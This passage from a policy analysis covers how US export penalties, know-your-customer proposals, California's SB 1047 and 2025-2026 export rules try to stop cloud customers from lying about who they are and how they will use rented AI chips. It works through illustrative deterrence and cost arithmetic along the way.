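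A court could sometimes take the model away. *Penalties*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets the punishments for export control violations, requires a convicted person to forfeit property traceable to the proceeds of the crime, and a prosecutor could argue that this includes a model. But a conviction takes years, and a model is easy to copy because it fits on a few disks, so seizing a copy in Virginia wouldn't help much if there were another in Shenzhen.

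Detection during the run is far more valuable than detection afterward. Suppose the provider has a chance q of cutting the customer off before the run yields anything useful. The customer then gets V only with probability 1 − q, and the condition becomes:

p × F > (1 − q) × V

If q is one half, the penalty needed is also half as large. That is somewhat optimistic, because developers save copies of a model during training, and a run stopped at 80% may still leave them with a useful model.

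The problem is less severe for inference. A company that rents chips to answer its users' questions needs them every day, so even if the provider discovers the lie late and cuts the company off, the company loses the future benefit and keeps only what it has already earned.

### One false statement, two customers

US export law can punish a customer for lying to a provider even if the customer never deals with the government. The U.S. Code forbids false statements and certifications made to the Commerce Department "indirectly through any other person", and the Bureau of Industry and Security repeats the ban in its regulations. The lie must be connected with an investigation, an export control document, or the movement of a controlled item, among other things.

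The November 2026 rule makes it harder for a customer that rents time on chips already in a data center to argue that no chips moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips responsible for the license, but it also covers a later change in which a data center starts providing access above the limit to a restricted company. A lie that causes such a change could plausibly count as a statement made in connection with a transfer, though a court would have to decide.

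The statute also treats a certification as continuing in effect, which suits a rental better than a one-time sale. A customer that honestly described its plans in January and changed them in March may have a false statement on file without writing anything new. But the explicit duty to report a change covers only statements made to the Commerce Department. A provider that wants to be told about changes would have to put that duty in its contract.

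The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, current to August 2026. It normally rises each year, but the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled the increase because a lapse in government funding had left no price data for October 2025.

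Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each, enough to exceed the November rule's limit, for 90 days. It certifies that the computing is not for any company headquartered in China, and that is a lie. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the rental costs:

1,000 × 24 × 90 × $2.50 = $5,400,000

If the rental is the transaction, the maximum penalty for the false statement is $10,800,000. Suppose the run is worth $8,000,000 to the customer. The table compares a US company that has other business to lose with a foreign shell company (one with no real operations) that has $50,000 in the bank. Apart from the legal maximum, the inputs are invented.

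| | US company with assets | Foreign shell company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the run to the customer | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10,800,000 | $10,800,000 |
| Penalty the government can collect | $10,800,000 | $50,000 |
| Other business lost if caught | $200,000,000 | None |
| Average cost of lying at a 10% chance of detection | $21,080,000 | $5,000 |

The civil penalty deters even the US company much less than the risk of losing $200,000,000 of other business does. With the penalty alone, lying would be profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded 74%. Adding the lost business lowers that threshold to below 4%. Part of that loss could come from the Commerce Department, which can ban a violator from exporting controlled items. The ban would hurt a chip designer with customers abroad much more than a firm that only rents computing power at home.

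Even certain detection wouldn't deter the shell company, which risks $50,000 for something worth $8,000,000. Prosecutors could in principle charge the people behind it, since a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000,000. That threat is serious for an executive who lives in Texas, but much less so for a director who stays in a country that won't extradite.

The maximum penalty also depends on what counts as the transaction. If the government treated the transaction as the supply of the chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum would rise to $60,000,000 and the US company's threshold on the penalty alone would fall to about 13%. The maximum could also depend on how often the customer has to sign. If each of ninety daily statements counted as a separate violation, each would carry the fixed amount, because a single day's rental is only $60,000, and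 the total would be about $33,700,000. Neither change would increase the amount collected from the shell company.

### Bigger fines

Officials who enforce the law want higher maximum penalties. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the present penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared them with the law on arms exports, which allows penalties of up to about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. He also said that violations had outgrown his office's resources and that violators were using more complicated international networks to hide what they did. Peters was asking for money and powers at the time, but his argument about penalties is consistent with the arithmetic above.

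A House bill would raise the fixed penalty to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 in April 2026 to send it to the full House, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2025). Senators Kennedy and Kim have introduced a bill, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, to increase the same penalties.

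If the maximum penalty were four times the rental, the US company in the example would face up to $21,600,000, and the chance of detection needed to deter it through the penalty alone would fall from 74% to 37%. A higher maximum would not deter the shell company, because it doesn't pay the penalty.

A multiple of the rental is also an odd measure of what the lie was worth. A customer normally expects a model to be worth more than the computing that went into it, and a successful one may be worth many times more. If the gain exceeds four times the rental, the proposed maximum penalty wouldn't deter even a customer certain to be caught and to pay, unless the customer had other things to lose.

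### Whether the provider should pay instead

When the government can't collect from the customer, it can look for someone else who could have stopped the violation. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither started nor mainly profited from but "might nonetheless be able to prevent". His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to punish employers who hire people without the right to work. A cloud provider that rents chips to a lying customer is in much the same position.

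The buyer's calculation gives one reason to choose the provider. The provider has buildings, bank accounts and a name, so a penalty against it can be collected. It is also easier to deter, because it earns only a margin on the rental and doesn't get the model. If the margin is 20%, the provider in the example makes $1,080,000. With a maximum penalty of $10,800,000, a detection chance just over 10% would be enough to stop it from renting to a customer it knew was lying, compared with the 74% needed to deter the customer.

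US enforcement already relies heavily on suppliers. In February 2026, Peters reported a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment to a company on a US blacklist called the Entity List. The settlement was the legal maximum of twice the shipments' value, so they were presumably worth about $126 million. He also cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting to listed companies, and a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers to such companies. His office had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in $192 million in penalties, not counting forfeitures. These sums show that the government can collect penalties from companies with something to lose, but Peters gave no comparable figure for shell companies.

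Holding the provider liable is harder to defend when it couldn't have known the customer was lying. If it owed the full penalty for every discovered lie, however well hidden, and half of all lies were discovered, each lying customer would cost it an average of $5,400,000. It would then refuse any applicant it thought had more than a 20% chance of lying. Among applicants with a 25% chance, it would refuse three honest customers for every liar. That would be absurd to prevent a missed tax payment of $80,000. Whether it would be absurd for a model that could help someone build a weapon depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and on whether the honest customers could rent elsewhere.

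A buyer who lies might also be able to rent elsewhere. If one provider refuses the shell company and another accepts it a week later, the first provider loses its margin and the buyer still gets the chips. Liability works better when it covers most of the providers that have the chips.

Liability can also depend on what the provider knew, a middle ground between full liability and full release. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as requiring a license only when the exporter or other supplier has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will serve a restricted company above the limit. This is closer to Missouri's good-faith rule than to section 317, and it will lead to similar disputes over what the supplier should have noticed. The U.S. Code separately forbids anyone to sell or service an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur,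 so a customer's signed statement wouldn't protect a provider that knew it was false.

### The customer who looks like a taxpayer

One could reply that all this concerns foreign shell companies, which most customers do not resemble. A US pharmaceutical company that rents chips to study proteins has a registered office, audited accounts and thousands of employees who might notice a lie. It will need more computing next year. The government can fine it, search its offices and prosecute its executives. It has much more in common with a manufacturer that signs exemption certificates than with the company in the right-hand column of the table.

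The tax model works fairly well for customers like these, even though a training run can't be undone. They won't risk a business worth billions for a run worth $8,000,000, and a provider that investigated each of them in depth would spend a lot and find very little. A signed statement is also useful as evidence, because it would make it harder for a company that lied to claim a misunderstanding.

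However, a US address alone is a poor sign of such a customer. Anyone can set up a US company with no assets, and a real company can rent computing for somebody else. A foreign company with a large US subsidiary, or one willing to leave a deposit, may be easier to penalize than a small firm in Delaware.

The problem also arises with genuine startups, which have staff and plans but not much money. A startup with $20 million in assets might have a chance to train a model worth $500 million. The most its shareholders can normally lose is the company, which is worth 4% of what they stand to gain. The fine therefore wouldn't deter its founders from lying, though principle or fear of prison might.

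## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, verify those identities, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model. The proposal apparently never became law, but it is the most detailed US attempt to write identity rules for the whole cloud business. These duties would not have applied to accounts belonging entirely to Americans. A customer's claim to be American would have worked rather like a claim to be exempt from sales tax, except that the provider couldn't accept it without checking.

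### An idea from banking

Banks have long had to find out who their customers are, a duty usually called know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI computing power.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would investigate only customers whose total number of operations would reach a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold at the time. The provider could calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours it billed, and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing than a leading AI developer or about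 as much.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the birth dates, nationalities and ID numbers of its owners and key staff. It would also outline how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would check the identity details against government registries and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as those with strong links to a country of concern.

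Egan and Heim were less confident about the description of purpose. A provider can collect these descriptions but may have trouble checking them, because it usually promises customers privacy and because training and inference can both use many chips. They suggested comparing the description with the order, including the hours requested and how the chips would be networked.

The history of banking suggests two risks for such a rule, noncompliance and evasion. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion. Customers who didn't want the bank to report a transaction of more than $10,000 split it into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could try something similar by dividing a project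 among several accounts or providers.

Egan and Heim suggested building on President Trump's January 2021 order on cloud customers. They proposed a light check for every customer and a thorough one for the largest. The Commerce Department did build on that order, but it divided customers mainly by nationality rather than size.

### From sign-up to annual certification

The White House's 2021 order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, targeted hackers who rent servers in the United States, attack from them, and move on before investigators can trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added two aims: reports on foreign customers that train large models, and identity checks by foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposed rule, also titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*,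 combined the aims of both orders.

The rule requires each provider to write a customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. At a minimum, the provider collects a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, the places where it will use the service, and the IP addresses it logs in from. A corporate customer also names its beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. The department left out national ID numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

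The identification program covers only who the customer is and where it will work, not what the customer intends to do. A tax certificate, by contrast, includes a reason for exemption.

The provider should then verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It can use documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation, or other methods, such as comparing the customer's answers with a commercial database. It can also combine the two. Its approach must let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer.

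That standard is stricter than the good faith some states expect of sellers. Missouri's rule can protect a seller that knows almost nothing about the buyer. A cloud provider that knew as little about its customer would have no grounds for a reasonable belief.

If the provider can't reach such a belief, its program must state when the provider will refuse the account, allow restricted use while it keeps checking, or close the account. The Streamlined agreement sets deadlines of 90 and 120 days, but the Bureau of Industry and Security left the timing to each provider.

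Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. That is short compared with the periods covered by tax disputes, since the Washington audio company had to defend rentals more than three years old. If investigators traced a harmful model to its developer three years after the account closed, the provider might already have deleted the records.

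Once a year, the provider certifies to the department that it has reviewed and updated its program and that the program complies with the rule. It also describes its methods and gives the number of foreign accounts it hasn't verified, with the date it will close each one if verification keeps failing. The provider therefore attests to the government, and the customer doesn't have to sign anything comparable to an exemption certificate.

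A provider could ask for an exemption from the identification program if it ran a program to deter abuse instead. It would have to look for "red flags", which the proposal defines as patterns or activities that indicate possible malicious cyber activity, and respond to them by, for example, contacting the customer or suspending the account. The Commerce secretary would decide on each request after consulting defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials, and could withdraw an exemption at any time. An exempt provider would shift effort from identifying customers to monitoring their behavior, but would still have to report large training runs.

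### The customer who claims to be American

The rule stops applying to an account once the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". This resembles an entity-based tax exemption.

Under section 317, a seller can accept a ticked box marked "charity". A ticked box wouldn't be enough under the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal, which would require the provider to use "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of any customer or owner that claims to be a US person.

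The proposal is inconsistent about how much diligence is enough. According to its explanatory section, providers need not verify the identity of customers whose accounts belong to US persons. But under the text of the regulation, an account is exempt only after the provider has verified the customer's US status, using the same documents or other methods it would use for a foreigner. A provider that followed the text would have to investigate every customer, not just foreign ones, because it can't know who is foreign until it has checked.

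The definition of a US person is broad and includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A tourist who rents a server from a hotel room in Chicago qualifies. So does a Delaware company with no employees, but the provider still has to ask who owns it. If the sole owner is a Chinese citizen living in Shenzhen, the account isn't exempt.

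Suppose that six foreign investors each own a sixth of that Delaware company, and an American manager alone controls it. No investor owns as much as 25%, so the manager is the only beneficial owner. The company can truthfully claim to have no foreign beneficial owners even though all of its money comes from abroad, so better checking wouldn't help.

Falsely claiming to be American would tempt a different kind of customer than a false tax certificate does. Any business can save money by avoiding sales tax, but an honest engineering firm in Oslo would gain little by pretending to be American. The proposal doesn't generally ban foreign customers, so the firm would answer some questions and wait for the provider to check the answers. Customers that need to hide have the most to gain from the lie, and they are also the most likely to take the trouble to get false papers.

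Punishing a customer for lying could also be awkward. Like the export statute, the proposal prohibits false statements that reach the department through someone else. But if the provider believes a customer's false claim to be American, the rule doesn't cover the account and the provider has nothing to report about it. The customer could argue that it never told the government anything. A state tax department avoids this problem because the buyer owes use tax whether or not it lied to the state.

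Egan and Heim's scheme mostly avoids the difficulty. It covers every customer above the threshold, including Americans, so pretending to be American wouldn't get anyone out of an identity check. But it wouldn't identify a hacker who rents one small server, and identifying such hackers was the original purpose of the 2021 order.

### What it means to know about a training run

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would require a provider to file a report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model later. Until then, the 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 43 times as many as 750 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each could perform in 90 days at 40% of full speed.

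The proposal's definition of knowledge comes from US export law. A provider knows a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists or will exist. Officials can infer this awareness if the provider consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

Three invented cases show how this might work. In the first, a foreign startup asks for thousands of chips for several months and tells the sales team about the language model it plans to release. The provider is aware of a high probability that the startup will train a model, which counts as knowledge even if the contract doesn't mention training. In the second, a sales manager suspects the customer is about to mention training and tells the customer not to say what the chips are for. This deliberate avoidance also counts as knowledge. In the third, a foreign customer says it will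 forecast the weather, and its order and everything else the provider has seen fit that explanation, so the provider doesn't have knowledge even if the customer is lying.

A signed statement of purpose would help the provider in the third case by showing what the provider had reason to believe. It would help little in the first case, where the provider has heard the customer's plans, and would not help in the second.

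The proposal requires a provider to know who its foreign customers are, but a provider that honestly doesn't know what they are training has nothing to report. The certification form partly closes this gap by requiring providers to describe their procedures and tools for identifying large training runs, although the proposal doesn't set a minimum standard for those tools.

Once a provider has knowledge, it must report within 15 days. The report identifies the customer and estimates the number of operations and the start and finish dates. It also describes how the customer protects its model and lists security incidents in the past four years that gave outsiders access to the model or its source code.

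The provider could estimate the number of operations from the order, but it would have to take the customer's word on whether somebody stole its source code three years ago. The provider would still have to certify that the whole report is "true, correct, and complete", and file a correction within 15 days of learning about a mistake.

The duty to report can also arise after the contract begins, because an answer that was honest at the start may not stay true, as with the grocery store's mops. In one example in the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the planned model falls outside the definition. The transaction becomes reportable when later changes to the training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the definition.

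The penalties in section 7.309 closely resemble those for export violations. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalties are the same as those for export violations.

The listed violations include having no identification program, failing to file a report, and making false statements to the department, but not being wrong about a customer. A provider that ran a sound program and was still deceived by a good forgery would have a reasonable defense, but the proposal has no equivalent of section 317 to guarantee it. The explanation of the penalties adds to the uncertainty by describing failure to report a training run as a violation if the provider "knows or should know" about it, which could cover a provider that was merely careless.

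The table compares the proposal with an on-time certificate under section 317.

| | Streamlined exemption certificate | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fact the customer states | That the purchase is exempt, and why | Who it is, who owns it, and whether all of them are US persons |
| Who checks | The seller checks that the form is complete; the state may audit the buyer | The provider checks identity; the department may inspect the provider's program |
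| Standard of doubt | None for the seller, apart from fraud and a few exceptions | Reasonable belief about identity; "knowledge" for training reports |
| Default without proof | The seller charges tax | The provider can't treat the customer as American, and must restrict, refuse or close an unverified account as its program specifies |
| Who pays for an error | The buyer owes the tax | The provider if its program or reporting was deficient; the customer if the government can show a punishable false statement |

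The largest difference, in the last row, is that the proposal has no equivalent of use tax to collect from a customer that turns out to be foreign. It therefore relies on the provider's conduct.

### Twenty minutes and $39

How much the provider should have to do also depends on the cost of checking. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an operations manager would need about 20 minutes to collect and verify one customer's details. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overhead, that is $39 per account. The bureau assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule.

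The estimated cost to the whole industry ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year, mostly because it was unclear how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure starts with 25 providers, while the high figure adds every American telecommunications reseller, for a total of 1,837 companies.

At the high end of the estimates, revising the written programs would cost about $72.8 million a year, slightly more than the $71.5 million for checking customers. A tax certificate is cheap partly because the states wrote one form for everyone. Under the proposal, each provider would write its own procedures and pay lawyers to review the updates.

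The department's modest estimate of its own costs seems to contain a mistake. The department assumed that two employees would each spend an average of ten hours reviewing each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. It gave the total as $409,200, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for data centers, web hosts and cloud providers, thought the industry estimate was far too low. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on a single KYC review. It also pointed out that the Census Bureau counts more than 17,000 companies in the category that best matches the rule.

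What banks spend on reviews is probably a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a small server. But the group was right that the number of checks matters greatly. If a provider opens 100,000 accounts a year and 10,000 belong to foreigners, checking only the foreigners at $39 each costs $390,000. If the provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign, the cost is $3.9 million, or $50 million at the banks' lowest figure of $500 per check.

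None of these costs is much of an obstacle for large customers. A web server rented for $10 a month takes more than four years to bring in $500, but even a $4,500 investigation would add less than 0.1% to the bill for a training run with $5,400,000 in rental costs. This difference strongly supports the kind of threshold that Egan and Heim wanted. It also weakens the case for relying on the customer's word in large AI rentals, where verification is cheap compared with the sale.

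### Taking the customer's word

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the department to withdraw the proposal. If the department refused, the group wanted "safe harbors", meaning conditions that would guarantee compliance for any provider that met them. Several of these would have let providers rely on what customers told them.

It gave a precedent from television, a federal captioning rule that lets a company that distributes programs rely on the program maker's certificate. If the certificate is false, the distributor isn't responsible unless it knew or should have known. This closely resembles the exemption certificate, with a condition about as strict as the Texas good-faith rule. So the federal government has used this design for a fact that one business knows better than another, although a missing caption does less harm than the customers the proposal targeted.

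The group wanted no identification duty for cloud services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as a US person, without asking about its owners, if the customer signed up from a US internet address, had a US billing address, or certified that it was a US person. The provider could accept a foreign individual's statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to think the statement was false. It would have to ask a foreign company for its owners' names at least twice around sign-up and again every year, but it would comply even if the company never answered.

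These conditions are looser than those for a tax exemption certificate. A buyer who wants a tax exemption has to claim it and is answerable for the claim. Under the safe harbor for US persons, a foreign customer could connect through a server in Virginia and never declare anything. The safe harbors also protect the provider, as a certificate protects the seller, but they add no penalty for a customer that lies.

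The group had a better argument about AI training. It wrote that providers can't monitor the work on their servers in enough detail to recognize a reportable model, and don't employ people who could judge the technical conditions. It therefore asked that providers be allowed to rely on the customer's certification. A customer normally knows far more than the provider about the model it is building. But the provider knows how many chips it is supplying and for how long, so it can doubt a customer that rents 10,000 of them for a supposedly small experiment. The group's request on AI models made no exception for a provider with reason to believe the certification was false, although its safe harbor for foreign individuals' identities did.

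Most of the arguments for verification came earlier, in response to a 2021 notice about the first order. The department received 21 comments and reported that commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify all prospective customers. Some opposed any exemptions. Others doubted that verification would work, because capable hackers would get around it.

A federal advisory committee on telecommunications shared those doubts, concluding in September 2023 that identity checks of the kind the 2021 order described "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted this finding as a reason to drop the proposal. The finding may well be a reason to do so, but it doesn't support the safe harbors, because a hacker who can get past a document check can also tick a box falsely. If hackers can get past both, the provider would do better to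 watch for attacks, as the abuse-deterrence option allows.

US status also seems poorly suited to self-declaration because it isn't especially hard to document. People have passports and companies have registration papers, although ownership can be harder to trace. There is a stronger case for accepting a customer's statement about what they plan to do.

### California asks about the plan

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Unlike the federal proposal, it required companies operating large computing clusters to assess customers' intended use, and it applied to customers of every nationality.

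The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which the bill initially defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each later use on that scale. It had to be able to promptly shut down the customer's training or use of models.

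The duty to "assess" fell somewhere between collecting a certificate and conducting an investigation. An operator couldn't just file the customer's answer, but the bill didn't specify how sure the operator had to be. It also didn't require the operator to turn away a customer that said yes. The developer had separate safety duties, and the operator's records would have helped the state's attorney general find out whether a developer had concealed a project.

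The bill would have required cluster customers to explain their plans before each large job, so it handled changes of plan better than a blanket tax certificate does. This requirement is practical because such jobs are rare and expensive.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not their use was risky. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't include SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters.

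### What became of the proposal

The Commerce Department hadn't issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and it appears not to have issued one by late 2026. A proposed rule doesn't bind anyone, so providers apparently never had a general duty to run these identification programs.

The proposal was based on two executive orders, one issued by President Trump in 2021 and the other by President Biden in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. That removed the presidential instruction to require reports on large training runs and identity checks by foreign resellers. He didn't revoke his own order that day.

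In June 2025 President Trump signed another order on cybersecurity. It amended the 2015 sanctions order, which declared the emergency that the 2021 order relies on. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements*, the changes limited those sanctions to foreign persons and left the frameworks of earlier orders mostly intact. The instruction to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers therefore seems to have survived, but there is no final rule to carry it out.

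By then, the government had shifted its attention from hackers to Chinese companies' use of advanced chips and turned to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November 2026 rule on remote access to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

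## Export rules on renting advanced chips from abroad

US export controls on advanced chips have mostly applied to the hardware itself. Until November 2026, a supplier needed a license to ship Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese company's data center, even one in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to the same Chinese company, and nobody needed a license for the rental.

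### Why renting was not exporting

The gap dates back to an advisory opinion, an official answer about how the export regulations apply. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those regulations. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014.

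The position makes sense if an export means something crosses a border. A customer who rents a chip sends data to it and gets results back, while the chip stays in its rack. The bureau took a similar view of software. Letting a foreign user run a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

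That describes fairly well what moves, but it covers little of what the customer gains. A company that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model, which is usually its reason for renting the chips.

### A promise from whoever receives the chips

The Biden administration tried to control chip rentals through a certificate. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. One exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. To use that exception, an exporter first had to get a certification from the company receiving the chips.

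According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the recipient had to state that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users or put them to prohibited uses. It also had to promise that, without the bureau's permission, it would not rent them to companies from outside these 19 places to train any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations and whose weights the developer kept private. That promise didn't cover renting for inference or smaller training runs.

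This is probably the closest US export rules have come to an exemption certificate. The recipient gave the supplier a written statement, and the supplier had to send it to the bureau in advance only for orders above 253,000,000 TPP. But unlike a buyer of plastic film, which makes a claim about its own plans, a data center company in Osaka would have been making promises about what its customers would do, so an honest statement could still have turned out to be wrong.

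The certificate was also a condition for using the exception, but it gave the exporter less protection than the release a seller gets under section 317. An exporter that knew the promise was false would still have risked violating the general ban on knowingly supplying a violator.

A separate exception for smaller buyers allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per year. The limit counted chips from all suppliers, so no single exporter could tell whether a buyer had reached it, and the buyer certified that it hadn't. Exporters had to send these certificates to the bureau within 30 days. Officials could then have added up one buyer's orders from several suppliers, much as a state can compare a taxpayer's claims across many shops.

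The rule was never tested in practice. Most of its duties were due to start on May 15, 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### Know-your-customer checks in Shanghai

The next rule with a provision on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January and made some exports easier. It covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The bureau used to presume it would deny licenses to export these chips to China, but it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter makes a set of certifications. Without them, the presumption of denial still applies, just as a seller without an exemption certificate has to charge sales tax.

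A buyer in China may itself be a cloud company, so one condition is that it uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users, such as military users. The exporter describes these procedures to the bureau and lists the intended cloud customers that are located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or that belong to companies from those places.

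If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer or its cloud customers comply with the limits on users. It must also verify that they won't pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless the bureau agrees. The exporter can do this through the buyer "if necessary". An American exporter may therefore sign a certification based on what a cloud company in Shanghai was told by its own customer.

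The rule is much stricter about the hardware than about remote users. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in any of the companies involved has to test samples from every shipment, but no independent body has to check the list of remote users. The bureau promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, though it's hard to see how it would do that often for the customers of a cloud company in Shanghai.

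The bureau expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems very low when each one must describe a foreign company's customer checks and name its remote users.

The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A supplier was therefore more likely to get a license to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to the same company's facility in Malaysia. The company could still rent H200s from another operator in Malaysia without anyone needing a license.

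### What the November rule covers

Under the rule of November 19, 2026, Section 744.24 of the export regulations still controls the movement of chips, but whether a license is needed now depends on who will use them remotely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export, though the mechanism is less direct than that. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing the bureau's old position without entirely overturning it.

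A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The customer's headquarters is the location that matters most. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the affected data centers as being in embargoed countries. A Beijing company is still covered if it opens an office in Singapore and signs the contract there. It is also covered if it rents through somebody else, because the rule includes indirect access and computing provided "for" a restricted company. An engineering firm in Oslo that rents chips to train a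 model for a client in Shenzhen could therefore bring the data center within the rule.

Individual owners are a harder case. Suppose a Chinese citizen living in Shenzhen owns a company that has its headquarters and staff in Singapore. The company has no parent, so it doesn't seem to be restricted. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons" in the listed places. The operator therefore has to find out about the owner, even though the owner's nationality doesn't decide whether a license is necessary. Such an owner may be a reason to check whether people in Shenzhen run the company, in which case its headquarters might not be in Singapore.

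The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center buys chips for European customers and a year later starts renting them to a restricted company above the limit, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. Similarly, the grocery store owes tax on its mops once it takes them off the shelf for its own use. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale. It also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

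Data centers that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue serving them without a license "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every couple of years, but much weaker for one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

The bureau now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them, because the government considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. The license requirement lets the government ask about a data center's customers before the chips arrive, while elsewhere the government relies on suppliers to recognize when they need a license.

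### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The January rule lists the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so the limit can't be lower than 12,000,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 571 of them. The chip's peak speed gives a closer answer. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore provide restricted companies with up to 757 H200s without a license. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the limit allows 94 full servers.

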